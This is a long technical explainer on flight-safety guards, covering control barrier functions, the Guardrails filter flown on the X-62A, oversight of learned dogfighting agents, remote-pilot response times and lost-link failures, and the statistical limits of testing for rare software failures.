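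Cross-checks cannot help if one fault removes all the measurements. The guard then needs its own sensors and power supply, which add weight and cost. A separate attitude sensor and battery might have kept Auto GCAS working over Korea, though the investigators never found the cause of the power loss.

Even with independent sensors, a simple switch can only leave the primary controller in charge or replace it completely. A filter, described in the next section, can intervene more gently by adjusting the primary controller's commands.

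## Can the guard correct a command instead of taking over?

The fighter from the last section, sinking at 100 metres per second, might be flying at 1 g when a switching guard takes over and immediately commands 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues write that such jumps can wear out the machinery that moves the control surfaces, interrupt equipment on board and feel abrupt to passengers. A guard that returns control too early can also make the command jump back and forth, which engineers call chatter.

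These drawbacks are greatest near the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. A fighter may need to fly along the border of a closed area, or just above a minimum height, for minutes at a time. A switching guard would force it off that path whenever it came too close to the limit. A sudden hard manoeuvre is also riskier near the edge of the envelope, because an aircraft close to its g-limit or stalling angle can't safely pull much harder.

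A safety filter changes the primary controller's command only as much as necessary to keep the aircraft safe. At each step, it takes the aircraft's state and the controller's command, and finds the closest safe command. If the controller's command is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

### Sets that the aircraft never has to leave

To build a filter, engineers need a precise meaning for "keeps the aircraft safe". They start with a set S of states. S is forward invariant under a given controller if an aircraft that starts in S stays in S:

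x(0) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

S is control invariant if at least one controller can achieve this with the forces the aircraft can produce. The safe set from earlier sections is the largest control invariant set that contains no failure state.

Suppose that the fighter must stay above a minimum height, or floor. Let z be its height above the floor, v its sink rate and a its greatest net upward acceleration, 39 m/s². The states with z ≥ 0 obey the rule, but they are not a control invariant set, because a pull-up from 100 metres per second takes 128 metres. If we ignore delays, the margin that matters while the aircraft is sinking is

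h = z − v²/(2a)

The states with h ≥ 0 form a control invariant set. During a full pull-up, the height and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant until the aircraft stops sinking.

### Control barrier functions

The filter could wait until h reaches zero and then demand the full pull-up, but that would be a switch again. A control barrier function spreads the intervention out. The filter requires that

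dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so it never falls below h(0)·e^(−αt) and never reaches zero. A function h qualifies as a control barrier function if every state in the set offers some command that meets this condition.

The usual filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

u_act = the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

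Here u_des is the primary controller's command and u_act is the command the aircraft receives. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (Autenrieb, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, uses the same kind of optimisation to keep aircraft inside their flight envelope.

For the sinking fighter, the condition works out as

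upward acceleration ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

With α at 0.5 per second and a margin of 100 metres, the fighter must accelerate upward at no less than half its maximum, which takes at least 3 g of lift. The filter therefore raises a pilot's command of 1 g to 3 g but leaves a command of 4 g unchanged. In a steady descent, it starts to act when the margin falls to v/α, or 200 metres. Raising α to 2 per second would delay this until the margin is 50 metres, but the filter would then have to build up to the full pull-up in a much shorter distance.

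The hard part is finding a suitable h. Its rate of change must depend directly on the command, and for many obvious choices it does not. The height z alone fails because its rate of change is −v, where v is the sink rate. Pulling on the stick changes the sink rate first and the height only later, so the command does not appear in the condition and the filter has nothing to adjust.

An aeroplane must bank before it can change its heading, so turning adds another step between a command and its effect on position. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of building h for an aircraft that has to avoid other traffic and stay on one side of a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. One standard construction could avoid the traffic but could fail at the geofence, because the resulting filter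 did not use the roll command. Another accounted for how position depends on heading and heading depends on bank angle. Its filter combined rolling, pitching and acceleration, and handled both the traffic and the geofence.

That filter's guarantee assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command. Limiting commands to what the aircraft can do would void the proof, so Molnar and colleagues tuned the filter until its commands stayed reasonable in their simulations. This is a serious gap for a real aircraft, because a filter that commands 7 g can't guarantee that an aircraft able to pull only 5 g will stay above the floor.

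### Why not compute the exact safe set?

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability takes the aircraft's limits into account from the start. For each state, it finds the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it flew the best possible manoeuvre from there. The states where this margin is zero or more make up the entire safe set. But a computer normally has to calculate these margins on a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. With 100 values for each variable, three variables need a million grid points and eight need 10¹⁶, which would take 10,000 terabytes to store at one byte per point.

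Checking a proposed barrier function runs into the same growth. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) considers barrier functions that are neural networks, which need checking because training does not guarantee that they meet the condition. Its monitor checks only the region that the system could enter in the next moments, and it can trigger a fail-safe if the condition might fail there. This avoids the enormous grid, but the monitor has to finish each check before the next observation arrives. It also finds a flaw only when the aircraft is about to reach it, so the aircraft still needs a backup that works from its current state.

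### Guardrails

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter, Guardrails, that checks during flight whether a backup manoeuvre within the aircraft's limits would still succeed. It needs neither a formula for the safe set nor a grid. The simulating monitor in the last section makes the same check, but Guardrails uses the size of the remaining margin as well as the yes-or-no answer.

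The designer supplies a margin h for the rules the aircraft must obey, a backup controller, and a small backup set of states that is easy to recognise as safe. Once the aircraft is in the backup set, the backup controller must keep it there. In the flight tests, the backup was a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever was shorter, and the backup set was the set of states in which the turn was complete. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, for example, such a turn has a radius of 2.4 kilometres, takes 37 seconds and puts 2 g on the aircraft.

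From the present state x, Guardrails predicts the backup manoeuvre for the next T seconds. If φ(t, x) is the predicted state after t seconds, the implicit margin is

h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of h(φ(t, x)) }

The first term, h_b, measures how far inside the backup set the manoeuvre ends. The second is the smallest margin at any point along the manoeuvre. The states where h_I is zero or more form the implicit safe set. From any of them, the aircraft can fly the whole backup manoeuvre without breaking a rule and finish somewhere it can stay.

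This set is forward invariant under the backup controller. Suppose the aircraft is in the set and flies the backup for one second. The new prediction is the old one with its first second removed and another second added at the end. The part that remains was already safe in the old prediction. The added second starts inside the backup set, and the aircraft never leaves that set under the backup controller. The new prediction therefore also succeeds, so the aircraft is still in the implicit safe set.

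The primary controller can fly freely inside the set as long as the backup controls the aircraft at its boundary. Guardrails achieves this by blending the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·u_des + λ·u_backup

λ = e^(−β·max{0, h_I})

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, so the pilot's command passes through, and it reaches 1 at the boundary, where only the backup's command is used. The designer also chooses β, which sets how early the transition begins.

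To see one step, put the fighter 228 metres above its floor, again sinking at 100 metres per second, and use the 5 g pull-up as the backup. The predicted pull-up bottoms out 100 metres above the floor, so h_I is 100 metres. With β at 0.01 per metre, λ = e^(−1) = 0.37. If the pilot asks for 1 g, the aircraft receives

0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 5 = 2.5 g

The table compares the three kinds of guard at this sink rate, with the same request for 1 g.

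| Margin | Switch | Barrier-function filter (α = 0.5 per second) | Blend (β = 0.01 per metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 1 g | 1 g | 1.2 g |
| 200 m | 1 g | 1 g | 1.5 g |
| 100 m | 1 g | 3 g | 2.5 g |
| 50 m | 1 g | 4 g | 3.4 g |
| 0 | 5 g | 5 g | 5 g |

The blend is cruder than the barrier-function filter. At a margin of 100 metres, a pilot who pulls 4 g gets 4.4 g, although 4 g was safe. A pilot who pushes to 0 g gets 1.8 g, where the barrier-function filter would still require 3 g. The harder the primary controller pushes towards the boundary, the closer the aircraft comes to it before the backup prevails. The average of two sensible manoeuvres can also be a poor one. If the pilot wants to pass an obstacle on the left and the backup turns right, an even blend steers the aircraft straight at it until λ rises further.

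In exchange, the blend is much easier to compute. An optimising filter built on h_I would have to calculate how a small change in each state variable alters the whole predicted manoeuvre. For the eight-variable aircraft model in Guardrails, that means computing 64 more quantities alongside the prediction. The blend needs only the value of h_I. It also allows h to be the smallest of several margins, so one filter can handle a fence and a floor together, provided that the single backup manoeuvre violates neither.

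The proof assumes that the predicted path is continuous, but a computer checks only a series of points along it. Hobbs and colleagues note that the aircraft could in principle leave the set between two points, and suggest closer spacing or an added margin. The proof also requires the backup set to be safe indefinitely. A completed turn away from one straight fence meets this condition, but inside a closed area the aircraft would soon reach the opposite side.

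### Fourteen tests on a fighter

The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified for testing control software. The school completed 14 test scenarios in five flights over Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024. Singletary and colleagues believe these were the first flights of a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-scale aeroplane. Earlier versions had flown on small drones, one of which was travelling at more than 100 kilometres per hour before it stopped short of a fence.

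A human pilot flew the aircraft in every scenario and repeatedly tried to break the limits on purpose.

| Limits in force | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | The command stopped at the limit, but the measured load overshot it slightly |
| Floor at 18,700 feet, ceiling at 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, and λ stayed below 1 throughout |
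| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then rolled hard towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed there, with λ close to 1 |
| Geofence and floor | Dived at about five degrees to reach both limits together | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, floor and load | Attacked the limits several times, in one test over ten minutes | The aircraft kept to the fence and the floor, with small overshoots in load |

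In one of the combined tests, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to fly along the fence. A level turn at that angle requires 3.9 g, so the aircraft was close to two limits at once. When the pilot turned away, Guardrails gave back control. The pilot then rolled the other way and flew at the fence again while lowering the nose. At the floor the pilot pulled up hard, and Guardrails allowed the pull but limited the command to 4 g.

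Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate. Their graphs show the aircraft on the safe side of every fence, floor and ceiling, but the paper does not give the smallest distances. The aircraft did exceed its load limit, by "fractions of a g". Guardrails did not use blending for this limit and only capped the command at 4 g. In the model, the load follows the command with a short lag and never overshoots, but the real controls behave in a more complicated way. A lower cap would probably fix this, but the overshoot is useful because it shows how far the aircraft departed from the model on which the proof depends.

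The model treats the aircraft as a point with no angle of attack or sideslip, and it ignores wind. It also has no equation for changes in airspeed, because Guardrails controlled only roll and load. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. As it stands, Guardrails would not stop a faulty controller from closing the throttle, even though the backup needs enough speed to turn tightly and pull hard.

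The researchers name two further weaknesses. Guardrails began to act rather far from the floor, which took away room the pilot could safely have used. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft also bounced gently up and down as λ rose and fell. A steeper blend or a stronger backup would reduce the bouncing but give the pilot less control near the limit. The team chose to preserve that control, but there would be less reason to do so with an autonomous controller in charge.

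Fourteen successes are weak evidence of reliability. Even if they had been a random sample of flights, they would rule out only failure rates above about one in five, at 95 per cent confidence. They are better evidence of the kind of opposition a guard can withstand, because an alert pilot fought this one for minutes, whereas the student whom Auto GCAS saved was unconscious. The pilot's resistance is closer to what a badly behaved controller might do, though software could also reverse its commands many times a second or combine them in ways that no test pilot would think of.

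### Learned controllers on the same aircraft

Like other guards, Guardrails could in principle supervise a neural network, but the researchers report no flight with one in control. The nearest published result is a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, who tested their barrier-function filter on a detailed model of the X-62A. A network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) flew the simulated aircraft towards another one. The filter adjusted the network's commands and the two aircraft missed each other, although the filter used a much simpler model than the simulation did. The simulation was set to stop if the aircraft exceeded limits on quantities such as load and angle of attack, and the researchers tuned the filter until the aircraft stayed within them. The test was mild because the network's only task was to hold level flight at a set height, heading and speed.

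An earlier safety analysis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), covers a planned flight test of a similar combination, in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another, with a guard to prevent collisions. A safety pilot would also watch and be ready to take control at any time. The limits would include extra space for that pilot to recover the aircraft, and the team would simulate every scenario before flying it.

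Much more aggressive learned controllers have flown on the X-62A, with different protection. In Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, learned agents flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), these were the first such dogfights in the air.

*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the agents started in simulators, where they won all five fights against human pilots but had not yet been trained to follow safety guidelines. Nothing in those simulations stopped them from overstressing the airframe. *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (Overt Defense, 2024) reports that the team added rules on structural limits shortly before the live tests.

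The programme then relied on training, testing and gradual steps. According to a Defense Department update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the team trained and tested the agents to stay within the flight envelope, avoid collisions and follow the rules of combat training, "in advance of formal verification methods". An agent had to show it could routinely fly safely before it flew the real aircraft. Flights began in late 2022, and 21 took place before the first dogfight. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first flights but some differences from the simulations.

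In the dogfights, the agents flew defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Safety pilots aboard could disconnect the agent independently of its software, but never had to during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video described by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

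This is good evidence that learned agents can obey safety rules during violent manoeuvres in conditions their developers prepared for, but it is not a guarantee like a filter's, whose proof does not depend on the agent. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the programme, sometimes within a day, and each change could in principle have invalidated earlier test results.

The Air Force has since moved in that direction. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. A photograph in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) shows two people leaving for one of the missions. According to the Test Pilot School's statement in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems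 Upgrades* (EIN Presswire), a parallel programme installed an outside developer's agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. The statement omits how the rules work, their results and whether a learned agent was flying when the school tested them.

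## Can a pilot on the ground handle what the machine cannot?

The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disconnect a learned agent at any moment. An uncrewed cargo aircraft has nobody aboard to do this, so most companies now seeking civil approval for one keep a remote pilot, who watches the flight from a control station and sends commands by radio. The remote pilot is meant to handle situations that no planner, monitor or guard was built for. To do so, the pilot must notice the problem, understand it and get a command to the aircraft in time for the command to work.

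### From the event to the command

The time from an event to the arrival of the remote pilot's command is a sum:

t = t_downlink + t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_enter + t_uplink

Radio delays are the smallest part of the remote pilot's problem. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a NASA chapter on human factors, puts the delay through a nearby ground antenna at about 100 milliseconds each way, mostly from signal processing. A round trip by satellite can take a second or more. Even delays under 100 milliseconds can make continuous steering harder, so nearly all remotely piloted aircraft stabilise themselves and the pilot only supervises.

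Remote pilots take longer to notice a problem because they cannot hear the engine or feel the aircraft move. One pilot told Hobbs and colleagues about a stuck throttle that went unnoticed until the aircraft had climbed 300 feet (90 metres) past its commanded altitude. Williams (2012), in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, tested 32 people, half of them licensed pilots, on a simulated 40-minute flight. In a silent control station, a quarter failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds. With engine noise and an audible alarm, everyone responded in time. The correct response was to press one button, so these times include almost no diagnosis.

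Alarms may also delay pilots' responses. When the aircraft drifted off its heading, three of the eight licensed pilots in the silent station responded before the display showed a warning, but none of the eight who expected an audible alarm did. Some people had clearly seen the drift and were waiting with the cursor over the button.

Understanding the situation is harder after hours of uneventful monitoring. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes how people disengage during long routine monitoring and must then make an intense effort at once when a rare hazard appears. Williams found no such effect, but that study used a 40-minute flight with four failures, which does not represent a quiet night of cargo flights well.

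The best measurements of the whole human response come from simulator trials of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) reports that the response took 17 seconds on average when the display showed which directions to avoid and the pilot had to choose a manoeuvre and usually clear it with air traffic control. When the display gave a direct order such as "climb", the response took about 2.8 seconds on average, though single responses ranged from under one second to more than ten.

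The standard allows pilots five seconds to respond to a first order and 2.5 seconds for later ones. *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2020) found in trials that pilots could consistently meet the five-second limit. They were less reliable when the orders kept changing, obeying 94 per cent of first orders to turn but fewer than half from the fourth update onwards.

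Better displays help somewhat. Fern, Rorie and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, divided the pilot's task into detecting a threat, determining a manoeuvre and executing it. In a simulation, 12 military drone pilots responded faster overall when displays gave them more information. Showing traffic on the main map instead of a separate screen made no significant difference.

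### Fourteen minutes or five seconds

If a Cessna 172's only engine stops 3,000 metres above the ground, the aeroplane can glide for 818 seconds at the glide ratio of 9 and speed of 33 metres per second used earlier. The twin-engine cargo aeroplane that loses an engine at 100 metres has about five seconds before it becomes uncontrollable.

| | Engine stops at 3,000 m | Engine stops at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
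| Time available | 818 s | 5 s |
| Radio delay, both ways | 1 s (satellite) | 0.2 s (ground antenna) |
| Average response | 17 s (pilot chooses the manoeuvre) | 2.8 s (display orders it) |
| Time left after an average response | 800 s | 2 s |
| Time left after a slow response | 647 s (pilot takes 170 s) | None (pilot takes 10 s) |

The response times come from traffic encounters, and a pilot could take much longer to respond to a confusing engine fault. That hardly matters at 3,000 metres, where a pilot who needs ten times the average response time still has more than ten minutes.

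At a hundred metres, even the average response leaves the aircraft only two seconds to react, and a hard real-time deadline must be met every time, not just on average. The 2.8-second figure also applies only if the software behind the display has already computed the correct action. Software that can display that action in time could carry it out itself and avoid the pilot's delay. ACAS Xu allows an autopilot to fly the ordered manoeuvre and the remote pilot to override it.

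So the remote pilot is useful mainly in slow emergencies. Even then, the pilot can help only while the radio link works, and a long glide can break that link. Hobbs notes that an aircraft far from its ground antenna may have to fly higher to stay in contact, but an aircraft without power can only descend.

### When the link fails

No radio link is perfectly reliable, so engineers give the aircraft a pre-set procedure to follow without the pilot. Hobbs describes three stages:

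1. The link drops, and the aircraft continues on its last command while a timer runs. Without the timer, it would abandon its route at every brief interruption.
2. When the timer expires, the aircraft starts its lost-link procedure. It may climb to regain the signal or fly to a chosen position.
3. The link returns and the pilot resumes control. The pilot must check that commands entered in the meantime do not cause a sudden manoeuvre, and decide whether the original plan still makes sense.

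The timer may need to be only a few seconds near an airport but can be much longer elsewhere. The link could drop after any command, and the aircraft would keep following that command during the first stage. If a pilot briefly turns an aircraft towards high ground at 60 metres per second, and the link drops with the timer set to 30 seconds, the aircraft flies another 1.8 kilometres towards the high ground before it does anything else.

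Pilots also weaken the lost-link procedure. One pilot's aircraft kept losing the link and turning for home, which wasted fuel, so the pilot set the timer to almost the full length of the mission. Another crew did not update the procedure during the flight, and the next crew found that a lost link would have sent the aircraft into terrain on its way to the next point. Hobbs cites research suggesting that pilots may need to update the procedure as often as every ten minutes.

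Losing the link usually cuts the pilot's radio contact with air traffic control too, because the aircraft relays the pilot's voice. One crew in this situation did not have the air traffic controllers' telephone number and took several minutes to find it. Controllers need to know what the aircraft will do next and when. A shared fault can cut the links to several aircraft at once.

### A second failure at the same time

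A lost-link procedure normally assumes that the rest of the aircraft works. This assumption failed in April 2006 on a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B near Nogales, Arizona. When the pilot's console froze, the pilot switched control to a second console without first matching its levers to the first console's. A lever on the second console was in the fuel cut-off position, so the engine stopped.

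The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link procedure. This procedure was to climb to 15,000 feet (4,600 metres) and follow a set course. The aircraft could not climb without an engine, and it crashed. Its transponder had stopped when the engine did, according to FlightGlobal's *NTSB issues recommendations to FAA on operating UAVs*.

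The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a required instructor. Among the contributing factors, it listed repeated console freezes, of which there had been 16 in the previous four months. Both sides of the argument about pilots can cite this accident, because a person shut off the fuel, but only after the console had frozen, a fault its operators had come to tolerate.

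An emergency shutdown can also fail. In July 2019 a remote pilot lost control of a 95-kilogram Alauda Airspeeder at a demonstration in England. According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the pilot operated the kill switch, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) and entered airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick. Its battery then ran out, and it crashed about 40 metres from occupied houses.

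A pilot on the ground can sometimes save the aircraft. In December 2020 both engines of an unmanned Tekever AR5 shut down near Lydd Airport in England, probably because of a data error on board. A pilot on the ground took control and landed it without damage, according to the accident report, *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2*. But this pilot could see the aircraft, and it was already circling beside the runway, advantages that a remote pilot hundreds of kilometres away would not have had.

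### How much safety does the person add?

A rough calculation shows what matters most. Let λ be the rate of dangerous events that the controller cannot handle alone, f the share that are too fast for a remote pilot, q the chance that the link is down, and m the chance that a connected pilot fails. Then

crash rate = λ × [f + (1 − f)(q + (1 − q)m)]

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 10 per million hours, the link is down 1 per cent of the time, and the pilot fails in one case in ten. If every event is slow enough for the remote pilot to respond, the pilot cuts the crash rate from 10 to about 1.1 per million hours. If half the events are too fast, the rate falls only to about 5.5. A better link or better training would then help very little, because the fast events alone account for 5 of the 5.5.

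The formula is optimistic because it assumes the link is no more likely to fail in an emergency than at any other time. It also assumes that each aircraft has its own pilot, although much of the expected saving comes from having one person supervise several. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center found that operators could deal with only one problem at a time, according to Aerospace America. They concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task. If one fault cut the links to ten aircraft, a single supervisor would have to explain ten lost-link procedures to air traffic control.

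### Three programmes in 2026

Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna 208B Caravan, a widely used single-engine aeroplane. Its system taxis, takes off, flies the route and lands while a remote pilot supervises. In October 2026 the company and the city of Albuquerque flew a Caravan there under a federal programme that gathers data for future certification rules. The company plans cargo flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. It flew a Caravan with nobody aboard in 2023, but the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was on the October flight, AVweb reports.

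Elroy Air designed a new aircraft, the Chaparral, to fly without a crew. It is a hybrid-electric aircraft that takes off vertically and carries more than 500 pounds (230 kilograms) for up to 450 miles (720 kilometres). In late August 2026 it flew for a week from Houma-Terrebonne Airport in Louisiana, under the same federal programme. Popa (2026) reports in *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* that it flew over houses with nobody aboard and shared the airport with other traffic under air traffic control. A week of flights provides useful experience of working with air traffic controllers, but is far too little to show that catastrophic failure is rare.

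Merlin has concentrated on getting its software through review. Its flight-control computer directs the aircraft's path, and a separate system interprets spoken instructions from air traffic control and replies. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that New Zealand's regulator, working with the FAA, completed the third stage of its software review of both systems in August 2026. This stage checks whether the company has tested and verified the software against its requirements, but it is not final certification.

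Merlin's speech system uses machine learning, and the company and the regulator needed a separate agreement on what evidence would be acceptable for it. AVweb's account of the Caravan mentions no learned component. TRT Haber, the Turkish broadcaster, reports that some manufacturers detect other aircraft with rule-based radar systems, avoiding AI because it complicates certification, while others rely on AI cameras to recognise distant objects. Engineers can check a radar rule against a written requirement, but recognising aircraft or runways in camera images doesn't reduce to simple rules.

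Companies are also divided over how to handle the radio. Some plan to have pilots on the ground talk to air traffic controllers, and others train language models on thousands of hours of recordings. Using a learned component for speech is sensible, because the aircraft can still talk to controllers if it loses contact with its pilot. Controllers also expect to hear each instruction repeated, so they can catch some errors. But if the system repeats "heading 120" correctly and then sends 110 to the flight-control computer, the controller can't detect the error from the radio. Human pilots make the same mistake, and Fern and colleagues' timeline of a pilot's response has a separate step for correcting it.

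### One pilot asleep

Research on airline crews also bears on what a pilot adds. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

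Their main concerns were these:

- In one simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect that a colleague was incapacitated. Existing sensors are less accurate, especially when the impairment is partial.
- A pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.
- The pilot flying alone has nobody to check decisions, and no system or procedure yet fills this gap.
- That pilot cannot leave the controls to use the toilet, perhaps for two and a half hours.

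The simulator results were less alarming than the conclusion. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal operation, and the lone pilots found their workload comfortable but boring. However, few crews took part. In another test, with a medical emergency in the cabin, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. The manufacturers also had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot.

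The result therefore shows only that safety has not been proved. EASA limits its conclusion to current cockpits. It wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew and reduces their workload, and to prove its benefits first with two pilots aboard. The international pilots' federation went somewhat further and called its own concerns "supported by science", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, considers the idea stalled for now.

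Remote pilots can work in shifts, so nobody has to wake a sleeping colleague, but they still need cross-checks. One crew's lost-link procedure would have flown the aircraft into terrain, and a second person caught the error at the handover.

### The accidents that did not happen

Developers argue that autonomous aircraft will reduce accidents because human error causes so many of them. Pilots' unions reply that crews routinely resolve problems that no checklist covers, as the Qantas captain did in 2008. Both claims can be true, but investigators count only the accidents that happen, not the ones that crews prevent.

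Even if pilots cause 70 per cent of a fleet's crashes, removing them may not cut crashes by 70 per cent, because pilots also prevent crashes. Suppose that investigators blame pilots for seven of a fleet's ten crashes, but the same pilots also resolved 100 faults that would otherwise have ended in a crash. Software that replaces them avoids the seven crashes but must handle the 100 faults. If it makes no fatal mistakes of its own, it must still resolve 93 of them to match the old record.

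The label "pilot error" biases the comparison further, because it can include crashes in which the machine failed first and the pilot did not save the aircraft. If two of the seven crashes were like this, removing the pilot would prevent only five. The software would then have to resolve 95 of 102 faults.

The unions' argument can also mislead, because crews sometimes correct their own mistakes and many of the problems they solve would not have led to a crash. For example, one of the remote pilots Hobbs quotes overrode an aircraft that had turned the wrong way into a holding pattern, which corrected a real error but probably did not save any lives.

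Remotely piloted aircraft have higher accident rates than crewed aircraft, but the rates don't show how much of the difference comes from having the pilot on the ground. In 2015 the US Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9 drones per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. Hobbs attributes the higher accident rates of remotely piloted aircraft partly to uncertified parts and a lack of backup systems, and partly to control stations designed with too little thought for the people using them.

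A count of successful interventions would be better evidence. It should be easier to make for remote pilots than for airline crews, because a control station can log every command. Someone would still have to replay each case in a simulator without the pilot's command to find out whether the aircraft would have crashed.

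## How much can testing and proof show before flight?

A manufacturer can build up a log of remote pilots' interventions only after the aircraft enter service. Before that, it has to rely on test flights, simulation, mathematical proof and analysis of what could go wrong. Test flights are the most realistic of these, but they give very weak evidence that a failure is extremely rare.

### Three billion hours

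Suppose that an aircraft fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it flies T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Engineers can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, every rate that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The highest rate left is

λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one per 333 hours. Showing that a failure condition meets the airliner limit of one per billion hours would require three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that long. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the software could mean starting again from zero.

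Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the classic version of this argument at NASA's Langley Research Center. They gave software a failure rate by treating its inputs as random, with a small chance that any one of them triggers a hidden flaw. If that chance is p and K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is

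P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

If a flight controller may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, a single test unit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. If the controller reads ten inputs a second, its probability of failing on each input can be no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

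Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On the fitted line, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to find.

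The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing for independence brings back the original problem that rare failures take too long to observe. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

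Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". These positions are compatible, since testing can establish a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours but not one in a billion.

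### Systems that rarely have to work

Emergency systems need less testing, because what matters is how often they fail when someone needs them. If a system succeeds in all of n independent attempts, the lowest success rate that engineers cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence is

s = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes, with no failures | Success rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 97% |
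| 3,000 | 99.9% |

Autoland's successful emergency landing near Denver in December 2025 is a single trial, so on its own it supports only the claim that Autoland works more than 5 per cent of the time. Garmin's own tests are much better evidence. In the earlier invented example, Autoland could fail once in 1,000 attempts and still meet the airliner limit. About 3,000 trials without a failure would show that its failure rate is no higher than that, and running that many is practical.

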